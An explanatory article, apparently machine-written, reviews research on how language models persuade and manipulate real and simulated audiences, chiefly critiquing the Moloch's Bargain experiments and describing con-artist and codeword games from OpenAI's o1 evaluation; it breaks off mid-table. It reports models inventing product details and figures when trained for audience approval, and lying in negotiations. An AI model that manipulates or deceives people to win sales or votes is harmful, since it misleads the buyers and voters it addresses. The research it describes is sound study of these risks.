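# How well language models persuade and manipulate simulated and real audiences in markets and politics

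## Persuasion, manipulation and simulated audiences

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict the next word from very large amounts of text, which enables it to write and hold a conversation. Companies and campaigns can use language models to win sales, votes, donations or attention. Researchers measure how well the models do this with real people and with audiences simulated by other models, and check whether the messages stay truthful. The research depends on a few distinctions, and the example of a small sale illustrates most of them.

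A shop selling a protective case for the Garmin Fenix 5X, a sports watch, could honestly point out that the case fits this watch, comes in several colours and costs less than a new screen. Shoppers can check each claim and may decide that none of them matters. Another pitch might read, "Careful owners don't leave a watch like this bare for one more day." It gives no information about the case and would work, if at all, through guilt and hurry. The shop would be lying if it praised the case's silicone with no reason to think there was any. This kind of pitch appeared in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), where a model trained on the reactions of simulated shoppers advertised a "soft and flexible silicone material" for a Fenix 5X case whose product description does not mention silicone.

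### What counts as manipulation

Most of this research uses "persuasion" to mean any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the target can examine and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning. A model's output counts as manipulative only if it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences; it does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to damage the person's decision-making in the process. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. The pitch about careful owners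 is therefore manipulation without deception, while the silicone pitch is both.

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory where much of that taxonomy originated, later built experiments on it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) keep the same definitions and add that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny. They also distinguish the harm of the manipulation itself (process harm) from the harm that the resulting belief or action may cause (outcome harm).

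Coercion and nudging are forms of influence distinct from persuasion. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines coercion as changing a person's incentives by threatening or imposing penalties. Nudging changes how options are presented, for instance by making one the default.

The word "deliberately" is awkward to apply to a computer program, so many researchers look at what the output does instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. Under that definition, rewarding pitches that shoppers preferred and getting more false product claims as a result is enough to count as deception, whether or not the model "meant" to mislead anyone about silicone.

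Other writers define these terms differently. Some use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes in its review of the field. Philosophers disagree about whether deception is a kind of manipulation or manipulation a kind of deception, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), and *Inter-Agent Influence* classes deception alongside persuasion, not as a type of it. One study's "persuasion" score may therefore include lies that another study would have counted separately.

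Even with agreed terms, persuasion and manipulation are hard to tell apart. A popular test is whether the influence bypasses reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) accepts that this test catches obvious cases, such as a chatbot that guilt-trips someone into giving to charity, but finds that it misses some manipulation and wrongly includes some legitimate influence. Peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without seeming to bypass their reason. Taking another person's word for something often involves no conscious reasoning, yet it would be odd to call all testimony manipulative. Real conversations also mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

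The hardest case is probably the selective use of true facts, where *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* says there is no clear line. Vague praise is similarly difficult. Another of El and Zou's trained models described the watch case as made from "high-quality materials", a claim that nobody could show to be false but that still encourages the shopper to expect more than the seller knows.

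### Models that play the audience

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides model training into three stages. In pre-training, the model acquires its general abilities by predicting missing words across billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and alignment adjusts it towards human preferences and safety requirements. Researchers often call the last two stages "post-training". Someone who wants a persuasive model can either give an existing model written instructions (a prompt) or train it further on messages that proved persuasive.

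Training of that kind needs many reactions to many messages, which simulated audiences can supply. The researcher tells a language model to play a customer, voter or user and to react to what it reads. Usually a single model plays everyone, and each prompt gives it a different persona in the form of a short biography or demographic profile. El and Zou used 20 biographies, with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in every role. Each simulated shopper read two competing pitches, wrote down some thoughts about them and picked one. For their simulated conversations, Akbulut and colleagues wrote simpler personas that varied only in expertise and resistance to advice. Each trait was either low or high, which gives four personas, including one who knows the subject well and tends to challenge whatever the chatbot recommends.

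Cost is the most obvious reason to use simulated audiences. El and Zou's training set held 1,024 products, so one pass through it with 20 personas yields 20,480 reactions. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports paying people $2.50 for each round of text conversation with a chatbot, with a median time of a little over nine minutes. At that rate, 20,480 rounds would cost about $51,000 and take some 3,200 hours of people's time. Choosing between two pitches is quicker than holding a conversation, so the actual cost would be lower, but it would recur with every new training run. *MetaPersona* (2026) puts the cost of constructing personas at under $0.50 per task, however large the population, although running the simulation usually costs more than that. Simulation is also faster, because there is no wait while a survey company finds participants.

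Researchers also want to avoid harming people. An experiment on manipulation exposes its participants to manipulation, so ethics boards limit how far it can go, and researchers have to debrief participants afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues ran simulated conversations alongside their human studies partly for this reason. They could push the model to behave worse in the simulations than they could allow with people, because no real person would read the output.

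All of this assumes that a model playing a person responds to persuasion roughly as a person would, as the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are fairly hopeful about simulation, but for now they recommend it for exploratory work such as pilot studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false positive. *MetaPersona* likewise presents simulated people as a complement to human data, and warns that propagandists could also use a realistic artificial audience to rehearse.

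### How researchers measure an effect

Studies with real people usually ask participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with the model, and rate the statement again. One person's change is weak evidence of persuasion, because people give slightly different answers when asked the same thing twice, and several minutes of thinking about a subject may move them whatever the chatbot writes. Researchers therefore add a control group, which gets a neutral conversation or some static information, and randomly assign participants to the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and every other trait, so a gap between their final ratings is evidence that the conversation caused the difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as this gap,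 calculated as the mean final rating in the treatment group minus the mean final rating in the control group.

Take an invented experiment with 1,000 people and the statement "The city should build a tram line."

| Group | Mean rating before | Mean rating after |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people who talk with a chatbot arguing for the tram | 48 | 58 |
| 500 people who talk with a chatbot about gardening | 48 | 50 |

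The first group rose by 10 points, but the gardeners rose by 2 without hearing any argument about trams, so the treatment effect is 58 − 50 = 8 percentage points. That average could mean that everybody moved 8 points, or that one person in five moved 40 and the rest didn't move. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

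Suppose a new version of the tram chatbot achieves an effect of 12 points, up from 8. The improvement can correctly be reported as 4 percentage points or as 50%, but the two figures leave very different impressions. Hackenburg and colleagues report both kinds of figure for a real comparison. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message from the same model, which made the conversation 41% more persuasive. The written message must therefore have moved them by about 7 points. Relative figures mislead most when the starting point is close to zero. In one of El and Zou's comparisons, the share of sales pitches with a misrepresentation rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about half a percentage point.

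Some outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a participant changed sides. If 40 of 100 people change sides after talking with a chatbot and 25 of 100 do so in the control group, the difference is 15 percentage points, or 60% more people. The odds ratio is 2, because odds of 40 to 60 are twice odds of 25 to 75. Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. With simulated buyers, researchers often count head-to-head wins instead. A model whose pitches beat a rival's in 56% of match-ups has an excess win rate of 6 percentage points, measured from an even split.

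The control group also affects what a reported effect measures. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that favoured one side, so their figures measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. If the control group instead chats about a neutral topic, the study compares persuasion with no persuasion, and its effects will tend to look larger for that reason alone.

None of these measures shows whether the model succeeded honestly. Akbulut and colleagues study manipulation, but they call their outcome measure "persuasive" efficacy because a participant may have changed their mind in response to either persuasion or manipulation. Researchers measure honesty separately, by checking the model's factual claims or by using a probe, a prompt that asks a second model whether a message contains a particular fault, such as a false product claim.

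People also do not always act on the views they report on a rating scale. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could influence actions as well as stated views among 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. The chatbots urged participants to sign real petitions, and a signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic.

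How much a version of the chatbot changed attitudes did not reliably predict how many signatures it gained. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Instructions to supply facts about the issue changed attitudes most and raised signing least. This may be because attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from those who already did. However, all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts (16 to 24 points), and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the two quantities barely varies. Still, a study that measures only opinions does not show how much a chatbot changes actions.

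Research on AI persuasion needs to establish how strong the effect is, whether greater persuasiveness comes with less honesty, and whether the results hold outside experiments. The last question is the least settled. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* found that nearly all experiments measured opinions immediately after the exchange, so they don't show how long the change lasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better there than human-written content. It suggests several reasons why laboratory experiments may overstate the effect. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, being wrong has more serious consequences in real life than in a survey, and people outside the laboratory may also hear opposing arguments. Simon adds that it is difficult to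 get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. Most of the human experiments avoid the problem of attention by paying participants to stay and talk.

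## Models trained to win simulated buyers, voters and social media users

The silicone watch case comes from a Stanford University experiment on how learning from an audience affects a language model's honesty. Batu El and James Zou posted the paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, in October 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists it for 2026. They trained two small models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users, then counted how many of the resulting messages were false or otherwise harmful. The trained models mostly won more often, and most types of harmful message became more common. El and Zou conclude that competing for an audience pushes models towards dishonesty, even when they are instructed to stay truthful. The evidence that training made the messages more appealing is fairly good, but the evidence that it made them less honest is, with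 one clear exception, weaker than the headline figures suggest.

### Two messages and twenty film characters

Each contest starts from a real text. The sales task uses Amazon descriptions of electronics, the election task uses biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and the social media task uses news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. For each task, El and Zou drew 1,024 texts for training and a separate 1,024 for testing.

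The model reads the text, writes reasoning that the audience never sees, and then writes its message. The prompts ask for a sales pitch that encourages customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description", a campaign speech that is compelling but faithful to the biography, and a post that aims for the most likes while keeping to the facts.

The 20 simulated people then read two messages about the same text, and each picks one. Their biographies come from a dataset of film characters, as the newsletter summary *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* notes. One is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and loves playing with her dog Toto. Another is the washed-up British actor from *Galaxy Quest*, who hates being typecast.

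The prompt requires shoppers to buy one of two products and voters to choose one of two candidates, so the "sales" and "votes" don't show whether anyone would buy or vote at all. Both pitches also describe the same product, and both speeches promote the same candidate, although the prompt presents them as rivals. The experiment therefore measures which wording the audience prefers for the same product or candidate.

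### Two ways to learn from the audience

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages for each text, the 20 characters vote, and the researchers discard the loser. They then train the model to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning that led to it. In symbols, training minimises this loss:

L_RFT(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(m_y | a) ]

Here *a* is the source text, m_y is the winning message with its reasoning, and π_θ(m_y | a) is the probability that a model with internal settings θ writes that message after reading *a*. E is the average over all training examples. The logarithm of a probability is negative and gets closer to zero as the probability rises, so the loss shrinks as winning messages become more likely.

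A vote shows which pitch won but gives no reason. El and Zou's other method, text feedback, also uses the thoughts that the characters wrote before choosing. A shopper might have liked the list of colours and found the opening pushy, for example. The model trains on the winning message as before, and also learns to predict all 20 comments:

L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λ E[ Σ log π_θ(t_i | a, m_1, m_2) ]

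The sum runs over the 20 characters, t_i is what character *i* wrote about the two messages, and λ, which El and Zou set to 1, controls how much the comments count. The hope is that a model that can predict what readers will like or dislike in a pitch will also write better pitches.

Neither formula contains a term for truth. If a false claim helps a message win, training makes that kind of message more likely. Only the instruction in the prompt and any tendency toward accuracy the model already had can counteract this.

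The two models were Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta. Both have about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. El and Zou trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save computing power, and went through the training data once. Each training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, so almost any company or campaign could use the method.

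### How often the trained models won

On the test texts, each trained model competed with its untrained version. A model that had learned nothing useful would win about 50% of the votes.

| Share of votes won against the untrained model | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
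| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 54.9% | 52.4% |

The "6.3% increase in sales" in the paper's abstract is an excess win rate, Llama's 56.3% in this table minus the 50% of an even split. If two sellers had been splitting 100 sales evenly and one of them adopted the trained model, that seller's sales would rise from 50 to about 56, an increase of nearly 13% rather than 6.3%, and the rival would lose the same number of sales. Total sales would not change, because every simulated shopper has to buy.

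Qwen hardly improved at selling, and its gains of 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points are hard to distinguish from chance. If all 20 characters judged one pair of pitches for each of the 1,024 test products, and their 20,480 votes were independent, chance alone would typically move the result by about 0.35 points. Assuming independence overstates the precision.

Text feedback did slightly better than rejection fine-tuning on average. When the two trained versions competed directly, the clearest difference was in Qwen's social media posts, where the text feedback version won 53.6% of the votes. El and Zou also tried both methods on GPT-4o mini, the model that played the audience. The advantage mostly disappeared with that model, and when the audience was the film characters, text feedback made its social media posts slightly less popular than before training.

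### Counting the faults

El and Zou checked the messages with five probes, in which GPT-4o judged each message alongside its source text. The table gives the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found each fault, averaged over three runs of the probe.

| Messages with the fault | Qwen untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
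|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

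Rates rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons with an untrained model, though most increases were small in absolute terms. With text feedback, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.27%, a relative increase of 40% but only about four more pitches per thousand. The largest increases were in Qwen's campaign speeches and social media posts. Populism in the speeches, already common before training, rose by just over 3 percentage points with either method. With text feedback, the share of posts containing disinformation rose by a similar amount from a much lower start, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024.

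Unlike Qwen, Llama invented figures in fewer of its posts after text feedback. The share fell from 7.78%, nearly five times Qwen's rate before training, to 5.53%, and the posts became more popular. So learning to please this audience does not have to make a model less accurate. The two models had similar rates after text feedback, possibly because the audience favoured a certain amount of numerical detail and training moved both models towards it, but two models are too few to be sure.

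One of El and Zou's examples concerns a bombing of the Shiite Hazara community in Quetta, Pakistan. The source article reported at least 78 deaths. The untrained model's post gave no figures, and the post after rejection fine-tuning correctly reported at least 78 dead and 180 injured. After text feedback, the post put the death toll at 80. Similarly, the watch-case pitches mentioned no material before training, "high-quality materials" after rejection fine-tuning, and silicone after text feedback. The untrained model called a congressional candidate a "defender of our Constitution". After either kind of training, it described the candidate as an opponent of the "radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution.

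Some of these examples are worse than others. A death toll of 80 misreports the article, but it is consistent with "at least 78" and could be careless rounding. The silicone was invented, which might matter to someone with an allergy. The attack on the progressive left may be unpleasant without being false.

The wording of the probe questions is a related problem. Both disinformation probes check only for a number or quantitative claim that is absent from the source, so they would miss an invented quotation and count a correct figure from elsewhere as disinformation. The misrepresentation probe uses language from US consumer law to test whether the message would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive conduct. Read literally, that describes a text that advises someone to cheat, not a pitch that itself deceives buyers by inventing a silicone case. GPT-4o may have understood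 what El and Zou meant, but the question doesn't cover whether the pitch matches the product description.

### The headline numbers

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. In both cases, the gain and the increases reported with it come from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from Llama after text feedback, where sales rose by 5.9 points. In the elections task, Llama gained 4.9 points of vote share after text feedback, while the disinformation and populism figures came from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points.

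Matching figures from the same run raises some of the reported harms and lowers others. Llama's 4.9-point election gain came with 26.2% more disinformation, which is higher than the headline figure, and 8.5% more populism, which is lower. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more unsafe encouragement, all come from one run. El and Zou's abstract on the ICML site still contains the mismatched pairs.

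Some of the percentages are based on very few messages, which matters more than the mixing up of the runs. The full results report the probe's three runs separately, as percentages that can be converted back into counts. Among 1,024 sales pitches from the untrained Llama, GPT-4o found 18 with misrepresentation in the first run, 26 in the second and 26 in the third. After training with text feedback, the counts were 28, 26 and 26. The second and third runs showed no change, so the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from the first, in which GPT-4o flagged unusually few of the untrained model's pitches.

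In October 2025 the linguist Mark Liberman discussed the paper in a Language Log blog post titled *"Moloch's bargain"?*, and one reader mocked the "spurious precision" of the 188.6%. The criticism is fair, because an original count of 18 faulty posts instead of 17 would have lowered the figure to about 172%. Chance is still unlikely to explain the increase. If the 1,024 posts are treated as random draws, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.8 percentage points between two rates of this size, and Qwen's rate rose by 3.1 points.

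Few other changes in the fault table pass that test. Llama's misrepresentation rose 0.3 points after text feedback, but chance alone would typically produce a change of 0.7. Election disinformation rose by 1.3 to 1.5 points, against roughly 1 point of noise. These rises are more convincing together than singly, because they occurred in both models under both methods. By this rough estimate, the best-supported change outside Qwen's posts is the fall in Llama's social media disinformation, which is about twice the noise. A proper analysis would compare messages written about the same source text and could detect somewhat smaller changes.

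El and Zou report how much the results vary when GPT-4o judges the messages again, but not how much they vary between training runs. They appear to have trained each combination of model, method and task only once, and a second run might produce a model that behaves differently.

### What twenty hand-checked messages can establish

El and Zou checked each probe against human judgement on ten messages with the fault and ten without it. For misrepresentation, GPT-4o flagged eight of the ten faulty pitches and none of the ten clean ones. The results for disinformation were similar. The populism probe flagged two of the ten speeches that human annotation had cleared. The probe for unsafe encouragement missed four of the ten bad posts, which El and Zou attribute to how subtle and context-dependent such encouragement can be.

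When only one pitch in a hundred is dishonest, the probe's reliability depends almost entirely on its false-alarm rate, so a score of 18 out of 20 is less reassuring than it would be if half of all pitches were dishonest. The hand check included only ten clean pitches, far too few to measure that rate. A probe that wrongly flagged a quarter of all clean pitches would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. A false-alarm rate of just 1% would produce about ten flags in 1,024 honest pitches, and GPT-4o flagged about nine of Qwen's before training. The hand check therefore can't show whether any of those nine contain real misrepresentation, or rule out that training changed the style of the pitches in a way that set off more false alarms.

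A better check would have been to read every flagged sales pitch from before and after training. There are so few that one person could do this in a day.

### Whether the lies did the selling

The simulated shoppers, played by GPT-4o mini, saw only the two pitches and not the product description, so a shopper who read that the case was silicone could not check whether it was. Similarly, voters did not see the candidate's biography, and social media users did not see the article. An invented detail could therefore backfire only if it sounded implausible.

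Suppose 2% of a model's drafts contain an invented detail, and such a draft beats an honest one 60% of the time because it sounds more specific. The model trains on the winning drafts, and about 2.4% of those will contain an invented detail. If shoppers could check the description and the draft with the invented detail lost 60% of the time, the share among the winners would be about 1.6%, and the same training method would teach the model to be more accurate. El and Zou accept this possibility and suggest training on reactions from real people, who have outside knowledge and may punish made-up details.

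The simulation resembles real markets and elections in that many shoppers read only the pitch and few voters look up a candidate's biography. But real shoppers can usually scroll down to the specifications, read reviews and return the product, and simulated buyers can't do any of these.

Even in the simulation, the faults that GPT-4o found can account for only a small part of the models' gains. Training with text feedback raised the share of Llama's pitches that contained misrepresentation by about 0.3 percentage points. If each of those extra pitches had won all 20 votes instead of half of them, they would account for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives at most 1.6 of 7.5 points. Most of the gain must have come from changes that the probes did not flag. Some of these may be harmless, such as a clearer first sentence, while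 others may be vague puffery like "high-quality materials".

If so, a company could throw away every flagged pitch and keep nearly all of the improvement. "Bargain" would then be a misleading word for the result, because it suggests that the seller has to give up honesty to get the sales. El and Zou propose using probes during training to suppress bad behaviour, but warn that no set of probes will catch everything.

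Qwen's sales results suggest the same thing. Its misrepresentation rate rose but its pitches became no more popular, so the audience is unlikely to have rewarded the misrepresentation. The increase may be noise, or fine-tuning a small model on its own output may make it a little less careful whatever the audience prefers. A model trained on randomly chosen drafts would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper has no such control.

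As statistical evidence for the link, El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between performance gains and increases in harmful behaviour in eight of ten combinations of model and probe. But with two training methods and one untrained model, each correlation rests on at most three points, and the untrained model is at zero on both scales. If both trained versions win more and have more faults, a positive correlation is almost automatic. In the sales task, the more successful trained version misrepresented less than the other for both Llama and Qwen, though the differences are tiny.

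### A second audience and a test with people

*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, which the education company DeepLearning.AI published in January 2026, calls the small number of simulated personas a significant limitation. But El and Zou had already repeated the whole experiment with bare demographic profiles in place of Dorothy and the other film characters. A profile might describe a 27-year-old man who lives in a city and has little education and a low income. El and Zou drew each trait at random, so the profiles do not match any real population, but they do show whether the results depend on the film characters.

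Both models still got better at winning in all three tasks when the audience was demographic profiles instead of film characters, and in most tasks they improved more. Qwen, which had barely improved at selling to film characters, won 57.7% of the demographic shoppers' votes after training with text feedback.

The faults followed a less regular pattern. The table shows the average relative change over both models and both training methods.

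| Average change in faults after training | Film characters | Demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Elections: populism | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Elections: disinformation | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | +22.1% | −5.7% |

Seven of the 20 individual comparisons now showed a fall, up from two. El and Zou read this as a partial replication in which the results for populism and misrepresentation held up, while those for the other faults depended on how the audience was described. They suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to almost everyone, while invented facts and risky encouragement may appeal to people with particular outlooks, which a biography conveys and a demographic profile leaves out. That could be right, but the models mostly gained more with the demographic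 audience while the faults mostly grew less, which fits poorly with the idea that larger gains bring more faults.

El and Zou mention another reason to doubt results from simulated audiences, which arises with text feedback. Training a model to predict GPT-4o mini's comments may teach it to write like GPT-4o mini, and language models tend to prefer text that resembles their own. Some of the apparent persuasiveness might then come from shared style.

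To test whether people would agree with the simulated shoppers, El and Zou recruited 40 participants online and showed them pairs of descriptions for 49 products. In each pair, the untrained Llama wrote one description and Llama trained with text feedback wrote the other. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks made 925 choices and preferred the trained model's description in 520 of them (56.2%), compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience.

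This striking match makes shared style an unlikely explanation for the whole gain, but it is less precise than it looks. El and Zou's significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, but about 19 people judged each pair, and people often agree about which of two texts is better. If choices about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error would roughly double and a result of 56.2% would no longer be statistically significant. The data also cover only 49 pairs, from one model and one task.

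The test also cannot show that people reward dishonesty. At Llama's rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained descriptions would contain a misrepresentation. Participants had no product information beyond the two descriptions, so they, like the simulated shoppers, could not check the claims.

El and Zou also defend using simulated shoppers on the grounds that people may soon send AI agents to shop for them, in which case a language model choosing between two pitches would represent the market fairly accurately. This is a reasonable argument for using a language model as the audience, but a weaker one for withholding the product description from it, since a shopping agent could read the specifications of every product it considered.

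### Is "misalignment" the right word?

The subtitle of *Moloch's Bargain* refers to "emergent misalignment". El and Zou cite earlier work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on a narrow set of unsafe examples and found harmful or deceptive behaviour well outside that area. *Moloch's Bargain* does not test for such a spread. El and Zou trained models to write sales pitches and then examined the pitches the trained models wrote, so they found a side effect within the task.

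The plainer term "misalignment" usually means that a model doesn't behave as its developers or users want. The silicone case fits this definition because the prompt told the model to stay true to the description and it did not. The Quetta figure fits for the same reason.

Populism is harder to classify as misalignment. The prompt asked for a compelling speech that was faithful to the biography, and a populist speech can be both. The probe checks for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which candidates of every party use. El and Zou acknowledge that populism can express genuine public feeling. They count it as misalignment because they think it oversimplifies issues, undermines trust in institutions and divides people into "us" and "them", and because the model adopts it merely to gain approval. Voters would be divided on that judgement. A reader of Liberman's post guessed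 that "alignment" must mean something like "good-ness", and liked that the word allows for one person's good being another's bad.

Whether a model is aligned also depends on whose wishes count. A seller who cares only about revenue may be content with an exaggerated pitch, so the model could be aligned with its owner and still harm the customer. El and Zou's subject is closer to this conflict of interest than to any fault in the model, which is why they turn to economics.

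### The race to the bottom

The title refers to *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Liberman traces the name through Alexander to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and then to an ancient god said to demand child sacrifice. Alexander uses Moloch to name situations where competition leads everyone to an outcome nobody wanted. Several rivals want the same thing, each can gain an edge by giving up something valuable, and they have no way to agree not to.

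El and Zou's figures can illustrate the trap with two hypothetical sellers who both use Llama and each choose whether to train it with text feedback. The table shows the first seller's share of sales.

| | Rival does not train | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Seller does not train | 50% | 44% |
| Seller trains | 56% | 50% |

Each seller does better by training, whatever its rival does. But if both train, each is back at 50%, and shoppers face any extra misrepresentation the training caused. El and Zou add that the public bears most of the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation, and that the companies responsible pay only when a court finds them liable. Economists call this a market failure because the people who make the decision don't bear all the harm it causes.

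The logic is sound if dishonesty really provides the edge, but if most of the gain comes from honest improvements, competition might mainly produce better-written advertisements. The experiment also tests only the first step of such a race. El and Zou trained each model once and compared it with its untrained version. They didn't let rivals train against each other over many rounds, so the results cannot show whether the faults would keep growing or level off.

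Dishonest sellers in real markets also face refunds, bad reviews, lawsuits and lost customers, which the simulation leaves out. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the original essay, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he appears to assume people are completely selfish, and that even people who were 95% selfish would behave quite differently. Competing sellers do sometimes keep their standards, out of conscience or to protect their reputation. These restraints are probably weakest where the damage is hard to trace to anyone, as with a slightly wrong death toll in a popular post.

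No direct replication of *Moloch's Bargain* appears to have come out in 2026, but other work that year examined whether dishonesty helps language models compete. In *PieArena* (2026), models negotiated deals with each other over several issues. Across 3,270 negotiations, a model that told one more lie per message than its opponent captured about 3.2 percentage points more of the value at stake. Models with better reputations than their opponents captured less. These results support El and Zou's fear, but the advantage is small and the findings are correlational, so lying may just accompany a tougher style of bargaining.

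*Evolving Deception* (2026) had models bid against each other and found that more deception did not mean more success. The models deceived frequently even when their instructions did not mention it. Explicit permission to deceive raised the deception score of GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78, but it did not win more often. In longer contests, one group of strong models won 80% of the time without any instruction about deception and 66% with permission to deceive. Some deception may help a bidder, while heavy deception hurts. If that holds elsewhere, competition could stop driving deception up well before it becomes extreme.

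Providers of AI models can also refuse to fine-tune them for persuasion. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on the election task through OpenAI's paid service, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe because the company blocks fine-tuning on election-related content. It accepted the sales and social media jobs. El and Zou see this as a sign that providers guard elections strictly but leave commercial persuasion largely alone, even though invented figures rose most sharply in their social media results. Such refusals work only when the customer needs the provider's servers. Anyone can download Llama and Qwen, and El and Zou trained both to write campaign speeches on their university's own machines.

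## Tests in which one model persuades another

El and Zou trained their models on an audience's choices before testing them. A simpler kind of test uses a model without this extra training. The researcher has it try to persuade a second model and counts how often it succeeds.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes two games of this kind. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and should spend it rationally. As the con artist, o1 got some money in 27% of 1,000 conversations but collected only 4% of the total available, or about $15 per successful con. Safety training made little difference, since a version of o1 without it got paid slightly less often and collected slightly more. It had mattered more for the preceding o1 models, for which safety measures cut the con artist's success rate from about 25% to about 11%, according to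 Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models*.

In MakeMeSay, the manipulator receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and has to get GPT-4o to say it first. The manipulator wins only if GPT-4o cannot guess the codeword afterwards. The o1 models did roughly 20% better as the manipulator than GPT-4o did. OpenAI notes that the game measures manipulation without triggering refusals, because playing a game breaks no rule. The finished o1 has no score on another of OpenAI's tests because it refused to write political messages. Refusals can also lower a model's score, so a low persuasion score does not always mean that the model persuades badly.

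### Changing a simulated voter's mind

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, version 1.5, February 2026) tested how well ten recent models could persuade one fixed "voter" model. In the attitude reversal experiment, the persuader tries to move the voter's stance towards a chosen position. Any movement towards that position counts as a success and any movement away as a backfire. In the voting experiment, the persuader tries to change the voter's decision, and each attempt either succeeds or fails.

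| Persuader | Mean shift in attitude | Success rate, attitudes | Success rate, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.21 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 4.37 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.97 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Grok 4 | 3.62 | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.96 | 89.0% | 71.4% |
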